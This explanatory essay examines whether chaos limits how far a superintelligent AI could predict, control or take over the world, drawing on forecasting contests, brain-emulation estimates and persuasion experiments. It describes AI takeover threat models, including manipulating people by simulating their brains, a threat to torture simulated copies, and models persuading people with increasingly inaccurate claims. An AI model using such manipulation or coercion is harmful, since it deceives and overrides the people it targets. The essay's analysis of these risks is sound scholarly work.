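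According to the data-rate theorem in control theory, feedback can hold an unstable linear system steady only if it supplies information at least as fast as the instability destroys it. If an error grows fivefold with each bounce, each bounce destroys log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information. At twenty bounces a second, the controller needs at least 46 bits per second, a tiny fraction of what a phone call carries. Controlling the ball therefore takes fairly little information, even though this error growth makes its motion practically impossible to forecast for even a second.

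Some critics added that chaos makes systems easier to steer, because a small push now has a large effect later. Space agencies do use this effect. In the 1980s NASA sent an ageing probe, ISEE-3, to a comet on the little fuel it had left, by way of several carefully aimed passes around the Moon. But this kind of steering requires predicting where a push will lead, and NASA could track its probe precisely and forecast its path for months. A push too small to distinguish from measurement error will still change where the system ends up, but nobody can predict how.

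### What control requires

Heninger and Johnson knew that unpredictable systems can be controllable. On its wiki page about humans, AI Impacts says that the controller must supply inputs "of the same sort" as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies, and must do so faster than the Lyapunov time. The page gives these requirements as a reason why brains may be uncontrollable, since a disturbance that began with the motion of molecules would need atom-sized corrections deep inside the brain.

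The condition about speed is sound, but the other one is ambiguous. A correction has to act on whatever has gone off course, which in the pinball example is the ball's position and velocity, but it doesn't have to act on the cause of the error. If a stray air molecule starts the error, the magnet can still correct the ball as a whole, as long as it does so before the error gets too large. Likewise, someone who wants to keep a colleague working on a project can remind them, without reversing the molecular event that distracted them. Correction would fail for behaviour that changes faster than anyone outside can observe and respond to, so precise control of a person's every movement looks impossible.

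The other wiki page ends by conceding three points about how much room for improvement chaos leaves. Many systems that people care about have so many variables that it is hard to prove they are chaotic. Engineers can sometimes remove the chaos or make it irrelevant. People can also sometimes control which pattern of chaotic motion occurs. AI Impacts concludes that truly unpredictable systems are rarer than chaotic ones, and that each case needs checking. The wiki page states the view better than the pinball post, whose premise is much more sweeping.

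Control, however, requires continuous contact with the system. If the camera fails, the ball is lost within four bounces. AI Impacts gives cloud seeding as an example of partial control over the weather, but notes that anyone steering the weather would have to adjust their inputs daily. They would also need instruments and equipment over much of the planet, which thinking cannot replace. An AI that needs such access also gives people more chances to notice what it is doing and cut it off.

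A subtle intervention in a company or an election will fade if an opponent keeps correcting for it, and the opponent may need far less intelligence than whoever planned it. People can also make themselves deliberately unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random will break even, on average, against any opponent who has to choose at the same moment. But an opponent who can react quickly enough doesn't need to predict the choice. Masatoshi Ishikawa's laboratory at the University of Tokyo built a robot hand that wins every time by watching the human's hand with a high-speed camera and reacting within milliseconds.

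### How much room there is above humans

Even where there is a limit on performance, humans may be far below it, and an AI could be much more capable than they are without reaching it. If the best human pinball player never got tired, had perfect timing and could play many machines at once, they would win nearly every competition.

Small advantages also add up. A competitor with a 55 percent chance of winning each of 101 independent rounds has an 84 percent chance of winning most of them. Over 401 rounds, the chance is 98 percent. So even if the accuracy of each prediction is tightly limited, the better predictor can still be very likely to win overall, as long as the contest has many rounds and no single loss ends it.

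Another objection is that the argument from chaos proves too much. The argument is that planning requires prediction, and that chaos is common and defeats prediction. If this ruled out a vastly capable AI, it would also rule out human achievements such as travelling to the Moon. Someone could reply that humans have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world and that only chaos is left. This would be very hard to show, and it would imply that human science and technology are close to finished. The objection refutes the view that chaos rules out an AI takeover, but not the narrower claim that performance on *some* tasks has a low ceiling, which is all that Heninger and Johnson's argument supports.

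In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) gave a more specific reason to expect little room to outperform humans. They argued that high intelligence is most useful for short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible. For long-term goals, even the best planner has to use rules of thumb. An AI running a company might then have no advantage over a human chief executive with AI advisers for the short-term work. As evidence, they cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives.

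AI Impacts finds several problems with this argument. The difficulty of prediction depends on how chaotic or complex the system is, rather than on the length of time. Astronomers, for example, can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Good rules of thumb are also hard to discover and apply, so the best possible performance may still take great skill, even if each increase in intelligence brings a smaller benefit. Chief executives may need charisma as well as intelligence, which would explain the Swedish data without time horizons. The data also describe who gets each job, and provide little evidence about whether more intelligent executives do it better. AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, since people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

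In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes that even a very powerful AI could predict a typical chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people and computers can now. He lists this among several limits on intelligence, along with slow experiments, missing data and human institutions. Yet he expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. The two views are consistent because a biologist can develop a vaccine without predicting the path of every molecule in a patient's body.

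The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much lower limits on AI performance. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that many important tasks have a lot of unavoidable error, and that humans are already close to the minimum. They make two testable predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

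### Forecasting contests

Machines have quickly caught up with professional forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Ben Wilson compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting website. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. Metaculus scores are logarithmic, so a 20-point lead means the professionals gave roughly 22 percent more probability to what happened, and a 0.26-point lead means about 0.3 percent more.

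In September 2026 AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. But luck affects who wins any one tournament, and the Cup does not test bots against a combined team of professionals, which is usually harder to beat than any individual. So the evidence comes close to refuting Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting, but does not yet refute it.

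The tie between the bots and humans doesn't show that either is near the limit of forecasting accuracy. The bots closed almost the whole gap in a single year, which gives little reason to expect them to stop at the human level. The gap was about as small in spring 2026 as in summer, which could be the start of a plateau or just chance.

Even if the bots and the professionals stayed tied, that would not show why. They read much of the same public news, so they may share a limit that comes from missing information. Better polls or satellite images could raise that limit, but no data that anyone could collect would raise a limit set by chaos. The evidence for a ceiling would be stronger if very different methods all converged on the same score, and if neither more computing power nor more information improved it any longer. Forecasters would also need to run this test separately for each kind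 of question, since an election next week and a war next year may have different ceilings.

### Persuading and manipulating people

AI Impacts argues that people may be harder to "hack" than some writers on AI suppose. A superintelligence might try to manipulate someone by simulating their brain, testing thousands of messages on the simulation and sending the one that worked best. This method fails if chaos makes an accurate simulation impossible. Tricks that depend on a person's exact response to a particular image or text also look less likely to work. AI Impacts suggests that the best available models of people may be rules of thumb like those we already use when we imagine ourselves in someone else's place, and that the limit on how far people can be persuaded could be fairly low. It proposes checking how far the most effective human brainwashing can go, but had not done so.

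The argument rules out one very ambitious method of manipulation, simulating the target's brain. Advertisers, fraudsters and cult leaders persuade people without doing this. A manipulator with many targets doesn't need to know which of them will give in. If a fraud works on one person in a thousand, trying it on a million people will produce about a thousand victims, however unpredictable each person is. A manipulator talking to a single target can watch that person's reactions and change approach, just as the magnet keeps correcting the ball.

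Altered images can influence people's choices on average without anyone having to predict a person's exact response. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pictures with faint alterations designed to fool image-recognition software. When asked which of two pictures looked more like a cat, for example, people chose the one altered to make software classify it as a cat more often than chance. The effect was small.

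The largest experiments on persuasion also suggest that persuading people does not require detailed knowledge of them as individuals. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the conversation to the individual had a much smaller effect. The most persuasive models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and these claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive.

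A smaller experiment found a larger role for personal information. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people each debate either another person or GPT-4. In debates where one side did better, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64 percent of the time when it was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation. Without those facts it did about as well as a human. In both cases GPT-4 used at most a few lines of description, without a model of the opponent's brain.

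In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) made a harder comparison, between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people paid to talk quiz takers into particular answers. Claude was more persuasive whether the answer was right or wrong. The quiz takers were paid for correct answers, so they earned less when they were persuaded of a wrong one. This counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction, although people have much less at stake in a quiz question than in their savings or loyalties.

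None of these experiments shows how persuasive an AI could become. The models tested are much weaker than today's, and changing an opinion in one conversation is far easier than controlling someone for months. AI Impacts has a stronger argument about long-term control, because friends, family and chance keep influencing a person whenever the manipulator is absent. But the experiments give no sign that chaos is what currently limits persuasion.

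AI Impacts also doubts a stranger threat from the literature on AI, in which a superintelligence says that it is running many copies of you and will torture them unless you obey. Since you might be one of the copies, you have a reason to give in. AI Impacts objects that chaos would prevent the AI from making good enough copies. However, the threat requires only that a copy have enough of your memories to be unsure whether it is the original, and it could be just as unsure even if its thoughts diverged from yours after a second.

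## What unpredictability implies for forecasts about AI

Heninger and Johnson also used chaos to ask how hard it would be to build a superintelligence. Their argument relies on whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to do what that brain does. An emulated human brain would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do everything a person can, so AGI can't be harder to build than an emulated brain. They conclude that if emulation turns out to be further away than someone expected, that person should think AGI is more likely to be extremely hard.

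### How much detail a brain model needs

A practical brain emulation would avoid simulating every atom by replacing each neuron with a few equations that keep only what matters to the rest of the brain. Heninger and Johnson argue that this coarse-graining fails if the neuron is chaotic, especially if its statistics drift or it can settle into several different patterns. The modeller then has to simulate the neuron's proteins and, if those also amplify smaller disturbances, its atoms, perhaps with quantum mechanics.

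Each step down costs far more computing power. AI Impacts lists estimates of what a human brain would need, many of them from a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith for the funder Open Philanthropy:

| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| John von Neumann's attempt in 1958 | 10¹¹ |
| Computing needed to do the retina's job, scaled up to the brain | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
| Number of synapses times firing rate | 10¹²–10¹⁷ |
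| Communication between neurons | 10¹⁶–10¹⁸ |
| Some of the complexity inside each neuron | 10¹⁶–10¹⁹ |
| Proteins, microtubules and dendrites | about 10²¹ |
| The brain's energy use and the physical minimum per operation | 10²²–10²³ |
| Random motion of molecules | 10⁴³ |

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that emulating a human brain would require about 10¹⁹ operations per second and one to three petabytes of memory. Simulating the random motion of its molecules would take about 80 more doublings of computing power. If chaos requires that level of detail, emulating a human brain is out of reach for the foreseeable future.

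But a chaotic neuron can still have a simple model. The Hindmarsh-Rose model, which AI Impacts itself describes, represents a whole neuron with three variables and still fires chaotically. It won't match a real neuron spike for spike, but it can fire in a similar way. The atmosphere is chaotic at the scale of storms, clouds and eddies, yet models that average over the eddies still produce realistic weather. This is a counterexample to AI Impacts' argument that fine details average out only at a scale that is not chaotic.

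Drifting or multistable chaos is a more serious problem because a simple model might get even the typical behaviour wrong. Nobody knows how much of the brain behaves like this, or how much of that behaviour matters for thinking.

### Whole bird emulation

Heninger (2023), in *Whole Bird Emulation requires Quantum Mechanics*, applied the same reasoning to birds. He opened the post with a colleague's comment that "This seems pretty wrong", labelled it "Written for engagement", and promised a more sober analysis.

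Robins and other migrating birds can sense the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. One leading hypothesis is that they do this with cryptochrome, a light-sensitive protein in the retina. When light hits the protein, an electron jumps from one molecule to another, leaving behind the electron it was paired with. The two electrons' spins, a quantum property, start out pointing in opposite directions. Magnetic fields can flip one spin so that the two become parallel, and the Earth's field affects how often this happens. Opposite and parallel pairs lead to different chemical products, so the retina could measure the field by comparing the amounts of each. In support, Heninger cites experiments in which weak magnetic fields, oscillating at frequencies that should disturb the spins, left birds unable to navigate.

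Heninger infers that emulating a bird requires quantum mechanics for at least this part of the bird. He adds that this makes other parts more likely to require it too, and that biologists would almost certainly have missed any more complicated cases.

Heninger's own caveats undo most of this argument. The behaviour of the two spins is easy to calculate, and the emulator only has to include how the mix of products depends on the magnetic field. Once someone has worked that out, the simulation can look it up in a table. All chemistry depends on quantum mechanics, but biologists routinely describe a reaction by its measured rate without modelling the quantum mechanics behind it.

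Quantum mechanics becomes an obstacle when many particles affect one another in ways that nobody can summarise so simply. In a reply to a reader on the AI Impacts blog, Heninger explained that the computation needed for an exact simulation grows exponentially with the number of particles. With 100 grid points in each direction, describing one particle takes a million numbers, two take a trillion, and ten take 10⁶⁰. He conceded that the bird's compass is simpler than even a two-particle problem, and took this mostly as evidence that the simplest quantum effects are the easiest to discover. That may be true, but it isn't evidence that the harder ones exist. AI Impacts knows of no evidence for anything similar in the human brain.

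The bird case is also less settled than Heninger's post suggests. Hore (2026), in *A hybrid compass mechanism combining radical pairs and magnetite crystals*, writes that much of the evidence for cryptochrome's role is indirect, and that nobody has measured a directional effect in any cryptochrome at the strength of the Earth's field. In simulations, the predicted signal shrinks as the model becomes more realistic. Turning the field changes the yield of one product by up to 2.2 percentage points when the model includes two atomic nuclei, but by less than 0.01 points when it includes fourteen. To find its direction to within 5 degrees from a signal that weak, a bird would need about 100 times as much light as it catches on a starlit night. Hore suggests that tiny magnetic crystals next to the protein might amplify the field.

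Behavioural tests now under way may settle whether cryptochrome is the birds' compass. CORDIS's *How songbirds could read the Earth's magnetic lines* describes a European project, co-led by Hore, which showed that purified robin cryptochrome responds to weak magnetic fields. The team has since found a way to put a heavier form of carbon into the light-absorbing part of the protein in living birds. If cryptochrome is the compass, this should change how the birds respond to the disruptive radio-frequency fields.

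AI Impacts' other example, photosynthesis, has held up less well. According to its wiki page, captured light energy reaches its destination more efficiently than classical physics allows because quantum coherence, a wave-like ability to explore several paths at once, helps it find the quickest route. Hong-Guang Duan and colleagues had already disputed this in *Nature does not rely on long-lived electronic quantum coherence for photosynthetic energy transfer* (2017). They found that coherence in a light-harvesting protein from bacteria died out within about 60 femtoseconds, too soon to help much. In 2021 Elinor Zerah Harush and Yonatan Dubi also concluded that photosynthesis probably does not use coherence to increase its efficiency.

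### Being as capable as a brain without copying one

AI Impacts says that even a copy of a brain "made as accurately as is physically possible" would stop matching the original within about a second. A copy made of living cells would diverge just as quickly, yet it would still be a working human brain with all the original's abilities. So an emulation that soon diverges from its original may be just as capable, and the argument about AGI requires only capability. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post agreed that chaos prevents anyone from forecasting a specific person's exact thoughts days ahead, but doubted that this makes AGI any harder.

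Chaos would still matter if brains used it to do something that computers can't. AI Impacts suspects that brains use it, since evolution would otherwise have removed more of it. The simplest use would be to make an animal unpredictable when that helps it. A commenter argued that a random number generator could replace chaos in any such role, because chaos has no predictable useful consequences beyond those of randomness.

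This goes a little too far, because if the rabbit's olfactory bulb stores smells as rhythms hidden within chaos, it depends on a structure that pure noise lacks. But computers can run chaotic equations as well as generate random numbers, so they could reproduce that structure.

Heninger still doubted that "a complicated deterministic system plus a simple random number generator" could model a human well. He wrote this in AI Impacts' *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape*, which lists opinions without most of the arguments behind them. Drifting statistics would not be enough to make him right, because a deterministic program with random inputs can produce them too. Even for a quantum system, a computer can in principle calculate the probabilities and pick an outcome at random, although this takes an impractical amount of computation when many particles are involved. His claim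 therefore seems to require large-scale quantum effects in the brain, for which there is no good evidence.

Even if emulation were impossible, AGI might still be achievable by another route, so how much a forecast should change depends on how much it relied on emulation. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving this century through emulation and, independently, an 80 percent chance through other kinds of AI. Their total is 84 percent, and ruling out emulation lowers it only to 80 percent. If they had given other kinds of AI a 10 percent chance, the total would fall from 28 percent to 10 percent.

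AI Impacts likewise limits its conclusion to people who saw brain emulation as a major reason to believe AGI is possible. Probably few such people remain, since today's AI systems did not come from copying brains. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without a bird's feathers or muscles.

### Where brain emulation stands

Heninger also cites the failure to emulate the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and whose wiring scientists have known since 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues report some progress since he wrote, with models that now reproduce specific behaviours of the worm inside a simulated body. But these are not complete emulations, which would also have to reproduce the internal causes of the worm's behaviour.

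Schons blames the slow progress on missing data rather than a lack of computing power, and this explanation doesn't require chaos. A single computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than enough for a worm. The difficulty is recording what the real neurons do. The worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and the best recordings capture only about half of its neurons, even when the worm is held still.

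In 2024 researchers published a model of all 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. It predicted reasonably well which neurons would fire when the fly tasted sugar, but most of the model's neurons were inactive, and the model could not fly or learn. The same year, a team at Fudan University used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. The simulation ran at 1/120th of normal speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. The team had to guess most of the wiring from a brain scan, and gave each neuron five to ten times fewer connections than a real one.

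Schons thinks people reading his essay may live to see a human brain running on a computer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says scientists consider it "a matter of when, not if", though probably a few decades away. But Zanichelli and colleagues say nobody yet knows which biological details an emulation needs, and they don't rule out that it must include individual molecules. Heninger's claim that emulation is impossible is therefore neither proven nor refuted.

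### Heninger's forecasts and the record

Heninger's list of opinions also contains his forecasts about AI. It dates from autumn 2023, judging by its place in AI Impacts' *Sitemap* (2023).

| Forecast in 2023 | Main reason | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation seems impossible on an ordinary computer | Chaos and quantum effects in the brain | Nobody has achieved it, even for a worm |
| AGI is "extraordinarily difficult or impossible" | Partly chaos, partly human creativity and choice of goals | Still open under his strict definition |
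| AI takes a long time to cross the human range at any particular skill | History of technology | Wrong for at least some skills |
| AI has little material effect on most people's lives | Small effect of earlier information technology | Too vague to score |
| About a 3 percent chance of doom | Gut feeling | Impossible to score |

Heninger's least accurate forecast so far did not depend on chaos. He pointed out that the best people at many tasks are at least ten times better than the worst, and that computers had taken decades to cross that range on the tasks where they had crossed it at all. Yet forecasting bots caught up with professionals in little more than a year. This covers only the top of the human range, but he might have expected slow progress there too. He also wrote that it shouldn't be surprising if AI progress stopped for a few decades, which has not happened.

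Heninger defines AGI as an AI that can do anything people can do, and do it better, including choosing its own goals and inventing new kinds of skill. One reader objected that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, had already shown creativity by finding new openings in Go. This demanding definition makes Heninger's forecast hard to refute, because an AI could transform the economy without meeting it.

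Heninger expected AI to become widespread without changing most people's lives much. He thought it about as plausible that progress would stop completely as that AI would show up in productivity statistics. AI has become widespread, but he set no date for his forecast and did not say what would count as a material effect on people's lives.

Heninger supports slowing AI despite his low estimate of doom. He argues that even a 1 percent chance of killing everyone is extremely high, since it amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and he rejects gambling with human survival however good the odds. He thinks the danger doesn't depend on AGI, because killing everyone would be easier than replicating everything that people do. He worries most about AI combined with other dangers, for example if it hacks nuclear arsenals or engineers viruses. Slowing AI also sacrifices fewer benefits if AI is less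 powerful than others expect. This case for caution doesn't depend on his claims about chaos.

### Whether AI progress is itself predictable

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* provides a larger record than one person's forecasts. In 2022 the institute asked 169 people to forecast risks to humanity and related trends. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers, including four about AI:

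| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions. Errors that all go in the same direction look more like a shared bias that forecasters could correct than like chaos, which would make forecasts miss in both directions, although four related questions are a small sample. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

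Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the rule either. This result doesn't show that the rule works well for AI in particular, because many of the questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly.

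Applying the distinction between a path and its statistics to AI is conjecture, because neither Heninger nor the institute argues that AI progress is chaotic, and nobody has measured whether small differences in its course grow exponentially. But the distinction suggests that overall trends in AI should be easier to forecast than particular events. Many groups work on similar problems, so if one misses an idea, another may find it a few months later. Average test scores might then rise steadily even though nobody could predict which company would make the next advance, or when.

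The trend could also change abruptly. A war that cut off the supply of chips, or an international agreement to stop development, would make past progress a poor guide to future progress, just as past behavior is a poor guide to a chaotic system whose statistics drift. Heninger assumes that such changes are possible when he argues for regulation, because he thinks technological development depends on its past course and laws made now can redirect it for a long time.

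Unpredictability alone is a reason to widen the range of dates for when AGI might arrive, in both directions. Heninger expected unforeseen problems to slow AI more often than unforeseen discoveries sped it up, but progress on the institute's four AI questions was faster than forecast. The institute's next questions have a 2030 deadline, and one is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.
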